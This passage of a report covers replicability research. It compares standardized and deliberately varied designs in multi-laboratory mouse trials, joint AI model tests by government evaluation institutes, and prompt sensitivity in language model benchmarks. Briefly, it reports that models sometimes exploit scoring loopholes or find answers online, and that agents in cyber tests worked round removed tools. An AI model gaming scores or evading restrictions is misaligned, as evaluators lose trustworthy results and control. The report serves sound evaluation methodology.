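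The team selected ten measures that were not strongly correlated, which avoids much of the problem with the earlier trials. Using several experimenters did not significantly increase the consistency of strain differences across laboratories or how often a laboratory's interval contained the overall effect. Under both designs, C57BL/6 mice reared up less often than DBA/2 mice in Bern, more often in Osnabrück and about equally often in Münster.

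The result might have depended on which experimenters were assigned to which design, so the team repeated the comparison with ten other allocations. In only one of them were strain differences significantly more consistent in the heterogenized design. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because ten tests at a 5 percent significance level can easily produce one false positive. However, a trial with three laboratories and ten measures could have missed a moderate improvement.

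In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023) varied where the mice came from. Breeding sites differ in environment, and their mice differ slightly in their genes even when they nominally belong to the same strain. Six laboratories in Bern and Zürich took part. For the standardized version, each laboratory ordered 24 male mice from a single site, and no two laboratories chose the same site. For the heterogenized version, each ordered six mice from each of the five other sites. Jaric personally tested all the mice in all six laboratories, with identical equipment.

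This setup gave deliberate variation a good chance to succeed. Under the standardized design, any effect of the breeding site added to the differences between laboratories, while under the heterogenized design every laboratory had nearly the same mixture of mice. Yet differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3 percent of the variance under both designs. Mixing the sites also did not make the mice within a laboratory more diverse. The mixed group varied more in 45 of 84 comparisons and less in the other 39.

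Jaric and colleagues suggest that professional breeders may be too similar. The six sites belonged to three companies, which probably follow similar procedures at all their sites. Male mice housed in pairs may also differ a good deal from each other, since one usually dominates the other.

Jaric and colleagues measured body weight, behavior on the elevated plus maze and blood values in a single strain of mice. Unlike the trials with two strains, this one had no treatment or strain difference to reproduce, so it tested whether laboratories obtain the same levels rather than the same effect. If one laboratory's scales read two grams too high, its average weights will be wrong, but the difference between its treated and untreated mice will still be right.

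### Sharing a protocol across laboratories

A laboratory standardizes by keeping its own conditions constant, for instance by testing every mouse under a light of 60 lux. Another laboratory may standardize just as strictly at 200 lux. The two laboratories harmonize when they adopt the same protocol, including the same light. Standardization reduces the scatter within each laboratory's data, while harmonization brings the laboratories' results closer together, provided that the protocol covers whatever made them differ.

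*Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings* (Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues, 2022) compared these practices in seven laboratories in Europe, Israel and the United States. The laboratories belonged to EQIPD, a consortium of universities and companies. They injected mice with salt water or MK-801, a drug that makes mice more active, and recorded how far each mouse moved in an open arena in 15 minutes.

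Each laboratory ran the experiment in three ways. Under the local protocol, each followed its usual practice, so the light in the arena ranged from 20 to 350 lux across laboratories. Under the harmonized protocol, all seven used the same cage size, handling method, arena, light level and testing hours. The heterogenized protocol changed only two of these factors. Each laboratory tested its mice in either dim or bright light (20 or 80 lux, instead of 50), and either early or late in the light phase of the day.

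The researchers divided the variance in distance, measured on a logarithmic scale, into three sources.

| Source of variance | Local | Harmonized | Harmonized and heterogenized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (how active its mice were overall) | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Drug by laboratory (how much the drug's effect differed) | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Remaining differences between mice | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

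Harmonization reduced the drug-by-laboratory variance to about a seventh. Adding deliberate variation did not reduce it further, and the estimate was somewhat higher (0.011 versus 0.006). Estimates from seven laboratories are imprecise, and in a separate analysis neither light nor time of day changed the drug's effect, so the heterogenized version was almost a second run of the harmonized experiment with new mice. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference, and the variation did not necessarily do harm.

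The laboratories had also run their local protocols about a year earlier. Across the two runs, the interaction between drug and date accounted for about 1 percent of the variance, compared with 27 percent for the interaction between drug and laboratory. A laboratory could therefore reproduce its own result almost exactly and still find a different effect size from the others.

These disagreements were mild, since all seven laboratories found that the drug increased activity under all three protocols. The researchers had chosen a dose with a strong effect. When they later used the harmonized protocol to test a low dose of clozapine, a drug that makes mice less active, two of the six participating laboratories found no significant effect.

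If seven harmonized laboratories all test at 50 lux, they may agree about an effect that exists only at 50 lux, and the variances would not reveal this. In this experiment, the heterogenized mice showed the same effect in dim and bright light, which ruled out that possibility. Deliberate variation was therefore useful even though it did not bring the laboratories' results closer together, as Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues also point out. Varying a factor that turns out not to matter adds no noise and needs no extra animals, and it widens the range of conditions for which the researchers have evidence.

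Outside mouse research, evidence about harmonization is mixed. In *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025), several laboratories ran experiments with harmonized protocols, but the treatment effect still depended on the laboratory for two species, the turnip sawfly and the red flour beetle. The paper also cites an analysis of coordinated ecological experiments in which more similar methods did not consistently lead to more similar results. The sites may have differed more than the methods did.

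### Why variation worked inside one laboratory

Deliberate variation has a better record when researchers repeat an experiment in the same laboratory. In *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019) tested 24 mice from each of two strains in Münster, a third in the morning, a third around noon and a third in the late afternoon. On several measures of anxiety and exploration, the strains differed in the morning or at noon but not in the afternoon. Researchers who tested only in the afternoon would have concluded that the strains were alike on those measures.

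Bodden and colleagues then regrouped the data into three simulated standardized experiments, each with mice tested at one time of day, and three simulated heterogenized experiments, each with mice tested at two different times. The strain differences were significantly more consistent across the heterogenized experiments (p = 0.001).

This was close to inevitable, because the standardized experiments differed only in the time of day, which the other design varied. Suppose the strain difference is 10, 20 and 60 seconds at the three times. The averages over two times are then 15, 35 and 40 seconds, so the range falls from 50 seconds to 25. Averaging each pair halves the spread of any three numbers. The informative finding is that time of day changes the difference between these strains, at least in this laboratory.

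Von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020), in *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population*, provided a stronger test because they ran new experiments for both designs. Over a year and a half, they compared four mouse strains eight times. Four of these experiments were conventional, with nine mice per strain tested together. The other four were each divided into three "mini-experiments" several weeks apart, with three mice per strain in each. The researchers let staff, temperature and other background conditions change between mini-experiments as they normally do over time, rather than choosing what would differ.

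The four strains form six pairs. In three of these pairs, mini-experiments gave significantly more consistent strain differences than the conventional design. In two of those three, the intervals from mini-experiments also contained the overall effect more often. In the other three pairs, the designs did not differ significantly, and the conventional design already gave fairly consistent results.

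The conventional experiments had little room for improvement in absolute terms. The researchers tested 96 combinations of strain pair and measure for signs that the strain difference changed between repetitions. They found four significant cases with the conventional design and none with mini-experiments. Chance alone would produce about five at a 5 percent significance level. The study supports spreading an experiment over time, but the problem this solved was small compared with the differences between laboratories in the other trials.

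Suman and Lino de Oliveira (2022), in *Systematic heterogenisation to improve reproducibility in animal studies*, noticed the same contrast between successes within one laboratory and modest results across several. Simple algebra accounts for it. Suppose that the variance between laboratories in the size of an effect has two parts,

$$\tau^2 = \tau_f^2 + \tau_o^2$$

where $\tau_f^2$ comes from a factor that a laboratory can vary, such as the experimenter, and $\tau_o^2$ comes from everything else. If each laboratory spreads its animals evenly over $m$ randomly chosen levels of the factor, the variance between laboratories becomes

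$$\frac{\tau_f^2}{m} + \tau_o^2$$

Deliberate variation reduces only the part of the differences between laboratories that comes from the varied factor, so it helps a great deal when that factor accounts for most of those differences and very little otherwise. In Bodden's simulated experiments, time of day was the only systematic difference, so $\tau_o^2$ was zero. Voelkl's simulation varied the laboratory itself, and with it every factor that differs between laboratories.

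Experimenters accounted for much less of the variance in the 2022 trial. In the median measure, the laboratory accounted for 25 percent and the experimenter for 5 percent, though both estimates are uncertain. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the systematic part of the variance of a one-experimenter laboratory's result around the overall average is 30 units, where one unit is 1 percent of the total variance. With three experimenters it would be $25 + 5/3$, or 26.7 units. This lowers the standard deviation by only about 6 percent, a change that a trial in three laboratories has almost no chance of detecting. Running the experiment in two laboratories with one experimenter each would halve the 30 units to 15.

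Similarly, the breeding site in Jaric's trial accounted for only 4.0 percent of the variance, while the laboratory accounted for 11.2 percent and particular combinations of the two for another 11.4 percent. In the EQIPD trial, light and time of day had no detectable effect.

Researchers had good reasons to expect these factors to matter more. Time of day mattered a lot in Bodden's experiment but not in the EQIPD trial, where the drug may have been too strong for time of day to make a difference. The experimenter mattered for pain responses in Mogil's laboratory. Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues think the experimenter's influence may depend on how much animal handling an experiment involves. A factor's importance in one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its importance in another, so researchers need to measure it for the result they care about.

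The alternative is to find what von Kortzfleisch and colleagues call an umbrella factor, which changes many known and unknown conditions at once. The best example is the laboratory, and the passage of time works the same way within one building. Suman and Lino de Oliveira propose trying the animals' sex, hormonal cycle or way of coping with stress as umbrella factors. Sex looks less promising after the EQIPD trial, where it made no difference to the effect of clozapine, but that result covers only one drug and one measure.

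AI evaluators may have an advantage here, although this is reasoning by analogy. When two teams test the same AI model, their tests differ mostly in prompts, scaffolds, budgets and scoring, which are far easier to list and vary than a building and its microbes. If these factors account for most of the variation in scores, deliberate variation could work better for AI models than it has for mice. An evaluator who varied only the wording of a prompt, when the scaffold caused most of the differences, would repeat the mistake made with the breeding sites.

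### The recommendation to vary conditions by default

In 2020, before most of this evidence appeared, a group of specialists in animal biology, experimental design and statistics recommended heterogenization as the default for almost all animal experiments, including early exploratory ones. They accepted strict standardization only if researchers had already shown that a result held under the different conditions in question, or if the research concerned one narrow setting, such as a disease that affects only one sex.

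They argued that standardization saves animals in a single experiment but wastes them over a research program, because each narrow result needs further experiments to show where else it holds. They recommended blocking, the design Würbel had already described to Katsnelson. The group declined to list factors that every study should vary, because nobody could say in advance which would matter.

This advice conflicts with the approach of van der Staay and colleagues, who would confirm a result under standard conditions before varying them. The group that gave the advice thinks a researcher who explores under one set of conditions is likely to spend the next experiments following up effects that don't occur under any others.

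Critics answered in a published letter that the method had too little direct evidence. They agreed with the general aim but counted only three experiments that had compared standardized and heterogenized designs: the 2010 mouse experiment, the disappointing trial in six laboratories, and an ecological study of small artificial ecosystems, in which genetic variety made laboratories' results more alike. They asked for more such comparisons before heterogenization became the standard. They also warned against letting conditions vary without a plan, because such variation is hard to remove in analysis and researchers may need more animals as a result. Würbel, Voelkl and colleagues responded in *Reply to 'It is time for an empirically informed paradigm shift'*.

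The trials of 2022 and 2023 made the comparisons that the critics had wanted, and the results justified their caution. The critics had suggested the experimenter as a promising factor to vary, but that did no better. Würbel was a coauthor of all three trials, and other members of the group that recommended the method also took part. They expected it to work, so the failures are hard to blame on hostile design. The failures are evidence against the particular factors and measures in those trials, and against assuming that any convenient variation will work. The case for repeating important experiments in several laboratories remains much stronger.

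Several recent projects take that route and rely on differences between laboratories for the variation. *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials* (2026), a tutorial, describes trials in which every laboratory follows the same protocol and the remaining differences between them serve as the heterogenization. The protocol for a sepsis study, *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* (2026), prescribes a common source of mice, procedures and supplies, but leaves the facilities and the number and experience of staff uncontrolled, expressly to avoid the standardization fallacy. In *Laboratory conditions matter* (2026), researchers at four sites likewise harmonized the factors they considered critical for a study of mouse housing and left the other differences in place. None of these projects includes a fully standardized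 version for comparison, so they cannot establish how much the variation helps.

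## Joint tests of the same models by government AI institutes

Since 2024, government institutes in several countries have tested the same AI models together and compared their methods, much as laboratories do in a multi-laboratory trial. The institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

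The members mainly wanted to learn how to test models, and none set out to compare a standardized evaluation with a varied one. Their exercises can still show how much a score depends on who runs the test, but only where several institutes ran the same test on the same model. This happened less often than one would expect in joint testing.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore |
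| Ten languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Singapore, with reruns of one language each by Japan and Australia |
| Cyber tests, February 2025 | Mistral Large | UK |
| Data leaks and fraud by agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Singapore, with extra variations by France and South Korea |
| Cyber tests of agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | UK, EU and Australia |
| Data leaks by agents, June 2026 | Three unnamed models | Singapore and South Korea |

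### Three institutes and one mathematics benchmark

In the pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The benchmark was too easy to reveal much about the model, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted to practice joint testing. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. But Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 percent and the US 96.4 percent.

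The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. GSM8K answers are scored only on the final number, so a program has to find that number in the model's text. If the program is written for a different format from the one the model uses, it marks a correct answer wrong. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, it gives no final number. After the institutes corrected their code, Singapore's accuracy rose to 96.2 percent.

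A reader could not have told from the usual error margins that Singapore's original score needed correcting. The UK and US gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard error for a benchmark of about 1,300 questions. That standard error measures how much the accuracy might change with a different sample of questions. All three institutes used the same questions, so it does not measure differences between institutes. Singapore's original score would have had a margin of about 0.8 points, but the correction changed the score by 6.3 points.

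The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions. The F1 score in the last column combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive, tuned to the benchmark | 82.7 |
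| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the published margins. This is a very rough estimate of how much institutes differ. If their scores follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. If all ten members had run the test and found the same spread, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points.

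Each prompt also ran at only one institute. The 4.2-point difference between Singapore and the UK may come from the worked examples, but it could equally include a parsing fault like the one in the mathematics test. If every institute had run all three prompts, the network could have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the institute, but this would have required three times as many runs.

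### Translated prompts and local graders

For the February 2025 exercise, members translated about 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages to test whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in each. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and the institutes then had people grade the responses in the languages they knew (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

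The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of Japanese responses and 15.0 percent of Telugu ones, but on 5 percent or fewer in four of the ten languages. The AI judge may be less accurate in Japanese, or Japan's graders may have applied the criteria more strictly than others did. Because institutes graded their own languages, it is impossible to tell which explanation is correct. Most languages also had few graders and little cross-checking.

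Canada's work on Cantonese shows that where a model is tested can legitimately change its score. The prompts used the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but the graders applied the law and customs familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some tests of whether a model respects copyright no longer made sense. For example, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A shared protocol could remove this difference only by having every institute apply the same country's law.

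Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different hardware or software for running the models. This nearly isolates the effect of the testing site. However, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), gives no figures for the reruns.

The UK ran all the cyber tests. It tested Mistral Large in English and Korean on the 40 tasks of Cybench, in which a model must break into systems or crack codes to find a hidden string of text. With ten attempts at each task in each language, that made 800 runs. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. These 130,000 runs leave very little error due to chance, but they don't measure differences between institutes, because one institute ran them all with one set-up.

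The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that members should agree on prompts and software before testing. Doing so let them spend less time reconciling their results than in the pilot and made it easier to compare languages. If several institutes had each run the standardized version, they could also have checked whether standardizing it made their scores agree.

### Varying one setting at a time

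In July 2025, the network published its exercise on agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

In the tests on data leaks and fraud, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, once per model. Averaged over languages, one model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the other in about 23 percent. South Korea tested the safer model at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each value, and found no significant change.

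The analysis also varied. That model's rate of safe behavior in English is 57 percent in Canada's chapter and 60 percent in France's, although both chapters appear to use Singapore's runs. They may differ in how they treated tasks that graders could not score.

The cyber tests are the part of the network's work closest to a dangerous capability evaluation. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labeled E and F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier benchmark. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

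| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then leveled off |
| Prompt | Baseline or one of two prompts asking for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect overall |
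| Tools | All, no Python tool or no command-line tools | Somewhat fewer successes; no significant effect overall |

Temperature affected the two models differently, and this kind of interaction can reverse a ranking. On Intercode, Model E tried about 142 percent more distinct commands at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55, but its average score fell by 39 percent. Model F was less sensitive, probably because two other settings restricted it to a short list of likely candidates for each word, which limited the effect of a high temperature. Model E had no such restriction. The summary and recommendations in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* identify Model F as the sensitive one, but the detailed results consistently point to Model E.

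The null result for prompts is somewhat uncertain, because an effect confined to one model or one benchmark would have looked smaller than it was. Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of its Intercode attempts with the baseline prompt, but in 62.0 and 62.8 percent with the alternatives. On Cybench it succeeded in about 10 percent of attempts or fewer with any prompt, so there was little room for a difference. The statistical analysis allowed the effect of temperature to differ between the models but listed no such term for prompts.

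Removing a tool restricted the models only weakly because Python and the command line were still installed on the machine. The models soon ran Python from the command line or commands from within Python. These workarounds used more tokens. On Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many without the Python tool, and Model F used 120 times as many. Seah and colleagues suggest more disruptive changes for future tests, such as removing Python from the machine altogether.

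Each institute varied different settings, so differences between institutes could be mistaken for effects of the settings. If one institute ran all the altered prompts, for example, a fault in its servers would look like an effect of the prompts. More runs would not have fixed this. The institutes did run baseline tests to check that their set-ups matched, but the statistical model has terms only for the benchmark, task, AI model and settings, so the published analysis cannot estimate the variance between institutes.

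Institutes that use matching set-ups can also share a faulty task and agree on a score that is too low. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file on the machine was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. In another task, which both models failed every time, the agent could not download a file that a person could open in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's.

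Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks and using the best ones for each model, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task is solvable. These rules are sensible for finding a model's strongest performance but less suitable for ranking models, since a model may rank higher because its testers searched harder for good settings. The advice on token limits also needs rechecking for each generation of models, because stronger agents can make use of extra tokens that did not help Models E and F.

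### Two pipelines for the same twelve tasks

The AI institutes of Singapore and South Korea came closer to a trial of independent laboratories. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two institutes tested three models on 12 office and customer-service tasks, six written by each institute. In one task, an agent has to email a meeting summary to the attendees, some of whom work for another company, without revealing to them that the agent's company is considering suing theirs. The tasks test whether an agent leaks data in ordinary use, not whether it could cause severe harm on purpose.

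The institutes shared the tasks, the scoring criteria and the AI judge, but each built its own software. In Singapore's version, the agent took turns with an AI model playing the user, while in South Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore relied more on simulated services, such as messaging systems, and South Korea more on live ones. The institutes deliberately kept these differences to see the same problem under "genuinely different conditions". Each institute ran every task ten times per model, which can help distinguish the software's effect from chance.

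These are the results for the six tasks that South Korea wrote:

| Model | Correctness criteria met, Singapore | Correctness criteria met, South Korea | Fully correct and safe runs, Singapore | Fully correct and safe runs, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Model A met the smallest share of correctness criteria in Singapore's tests and the largest in South Korea's. Baek and colleagues see the differences between the institutes' scores as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software. However, the models ranked in the same order at both institutes on the stricter measure, the share of runs completed both correctly and safely. The order also matched on the Singaporean tasks alone, although Model B scored 58.3 percent on them in Singapore and only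 35.0 percent in South Korea. Whether the institutes agree on the best model therefore depends partly on how they summarize the runs.

The results also depend on how the institutes count unfinished runs. On the Korean tasks, Singapore excluded the 17 of its 180 runs that reached its step limit, eight of them by Model C. South Korea had no such runs. If Singapore's unfinished runs count as meeting no criteria, its scores become about 81, 87 and 79 percent for Models A, B and C. That is a harsh assumption, because an agent may meet several criteria before it runs out of steps. Under this assumption, the gap between the two institutes' scores shrinks from 15.5 points to about 5 for Model C but grows from about 4 points to 9 for Model A. Model A also moves out of last place in Singapore's results.

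The software probably accounts for some of the rest. In South Korea, 19.1 percent of the safety criteria for Model C on these tasks could not be scored because the agent never reached the step where it might have leaked something, compared with 2.5 percent in Singapore. Model C seems to have got stuck more often in South Korea's version, though Singapore may have had similar failures in the runs it left out.

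Of all the exercises, this one gives the most evidence about how much a result depends on the team that produced it. Comparing two institutes is enough to show that the choice of software matters, but not how large such differences typically are. It also cannot show which component was responsible, because the two versions differed in several ways at once. Unlike the seven-laboratory mouse trial, the exercise had no stage in which both institutes used the same version, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement that would have removed.

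### Correcting a discrepancy or reporting it

When two institutes get different scores for the same model, they can look for a mistake and correct it, or they can use the gap to judge how far to trust a single institute's score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did both in its pilot. It corrected the mathematics scores, but for reading comprehension it reported the range of results under different prompts, which it considered a fuller description of what the model could do.

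Correcting a gap in results is clearly right when it comes from a procedure nobody would defend, such as a program that marks right answers wrong. But if the gap comes from using two reasonable prompts, both are legitimate ways to test a model, so settling on one would only hide the gap.

Singapore discovered its error by comparing its results with those of two other institutes. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the three mathematics scores from 3.4 points to 0.9. A team that tests a model alone has no such comparison and could miss a similar error, so the larger figure is more relevant to a score from a single team.

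The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), allows both approaches. It asks evaluators to score all models the same way but lets them decide how strictly to standardize prompts and settings based on the test's purpose. It also advises them to check early results against published scores and investigate any substantial discrepancy. The document covers automatically scored questions, not agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

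Checking against published scores can catch faults such as a hosting company serving a degraded copy of the model. But an institute that looks for errors only when its score differs from the published one will stop looking once the two match. If both scores contain the same error, as they would with the misnamed file in Intercode, neither party will find it. Institutes that correct only surprising results will also appear to agree more closely than independent teams do.

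All the faults described above made models look weaker than they were, so an evaluator measuring the strongest performance a model can reach on a dangerous capability should give more weight to the higher of two scores, provided that it is genuine. NAAIMES warns that models sometimes find answers online or exploit loopholes in the scoring, so evaluators need to read the transcripts of surprising successes as well as surprising failures. It also advises them to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, since the best of many prompts will otherwise look better than it is.

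Institutes can put a discrepancy to both uses. Each could first run its own version of a test without seeing the others' results, and record the score. The institutes could then exchange code, correct the mistakes they all agree on, and run the test again. The spread of the first scores would show how far to trust a team working alone, and the spread of the second would show how much disagreement remains after those corrections. The pilot came close to this with its mathematics test, but only three institutes took part, and the model had almost mastered the benchmark.

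## One prompt against many prompts

A team working alone can't compare its score with another institute's, but it can run the same test with many prompts. The statistical argument for doing so comes from the psychology of language and is older than language models.

### A few words treated as all words

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark made the argument in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Suppose that people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks a few of each at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Some words are easier than others, so both results are correct for the words chosen, but both experimenters generalize to all nouns and verbs. Their significance tests account for variation between people but not between words, so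 testing more people would only make each experimenter more certain of a false claim.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. According to *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension*, researchers in the field now routinely treat the words as a random sample too, so that their findings extend to words they did not test.

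Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, applied the argument to claims about GPT-4. They made lists from two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked the model how many times one of them appeared. One wording put the question before the list, and the other put it after. They also tried the words "airedale" and "aspidistra", and lists in which about 70 percent of the entries were mangoes instead of about half. For each condition, they measured the percentage of correct answers on 500 random lists.

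| List length | Question first | List first | Question first, airedale/aspidistra | Question first, 70% mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

GPT-4 counted lists of 20 correctly 48.2 percent of the time, with the usual margin of error of about 4.4 points. That margin covers only the random choice of lists, so it doesn't account for changes in the prompt, and putting the list first raised accuracy by 28 points. The 48.2 percent figure holds for one wording and one pair of words. Concluding from it that GPT-4 counts 20-item lists correctly about half the time would be the mistake Clark described.

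Two wordings are enough to show that wording affects accuracy, but far too few to estimate how much accuracy varies across all reasonable wordings. The prompts also didn't ask GPT-4 to work step by step, and a current model with tools could count the list with a line of code. But Ball and colleagues point out that deciding when to use a tool is itself a task, and success at it may also depend on the wording.

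### From LLaMA-2 to GPT-5

Other researchers had already begun to measure prompt sensitivity on a large scale. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and separators. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using well over a hundred paraphrased instructions for most tasks. On one task, the same model ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

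Mizrahi and colleagues also argued that evaluators should choose how to combine results from different prompts based on their purpose. A developer who wants a robust model should look at performance across many prompts, while someone building a single application can compare models using each one's best prompts. In one benchmark, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each had its best prompts, but did worse on average across prompts.

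The models in those studies are now far behind the frontier. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Brittlebench*, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though stronger models have succeeded both since their release in 2025. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst version of each kind of change.

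| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 9.32 | 6.49 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 0.77 | 1.87 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 4.75 | 1.56 |
| Paraphrase | 5.66 | 0.38 |

A typical version would lower the score less than the worst one, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in normal use. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of damage to the words fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Among six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases, although even a swap between two closely matched models counts as a change in ranking.

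Newer and larger models aren't reliably more stable when instructions are paraphrased. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrasing but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive.

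All of these studies concern short questions or ratings. In the institutes' joint cyber tests, which come closer to a dangerous capability evaluation, changing the prompt had no significant overall effect.

### Wrong answers and wrong marks

Some of this sensitivity comes from scoring programs that mark correct answers wrong, as Singapore's did in the institutes' joint mathematics test. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors explain much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers had attributed to the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared conventional scoring with scoring by an AI judge. Conventional scoring either searches the output for an answer in a fixed form or, for multiple choice, checks which option the model assigns the highest probability. The AI judge decides whether the model's free-form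 answer means the same as the correct one.

Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The AI judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. People who marked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge. A well-written scoring program can work equally well, since rankings on a mathematics benchmark were about as stable with a program that recognized equivalent expressions as with the judge.

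This considerably weakens the early evidence, because Sclar and colleagues mainly compared probabilities and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on most of their tasks. It also fits the results of Romanou and colleagues, who found that even the worst paraphrase lowered the scores of every model except GPT-5 by less than 1.2 points.

Better scoring didn't remove all of the sensitivity to the prompt. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rankings of the same four open models under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.50 when the AI judge scored the answers, up from 0.15. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions, the mark was the same under all 12 templates for only 52 percent of the questions. The scoring program can't have caused those differences, though many of them may come from guessing on questions that were too hard for a small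 model.

An average score can stay nearly constant while individual answers change, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found this instability in four open models. On average, 54 percent of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

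The error formula for a capability score divides the interaction between condition and task, $\sigma^2_{ct}$, by the number of conditions times the number of tasks, so the interaction has little effect on the average of a long test. The interaction matters much more to an evaluator who wants to know which attacks a model can carry out at all. Suppose two prompts each let a model solve 20 of 40 tasks, but only 10 of those tasks are the same. Either prompt alone gives a score of 50 percent, but a misuser who tried both could solve 30 tasks, or 75 percent. The evaluator would also have to repeat each prompt, because two runs of the same prompt can succeed on different tasks by chance.

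### Why more test items cannot replace more prompts

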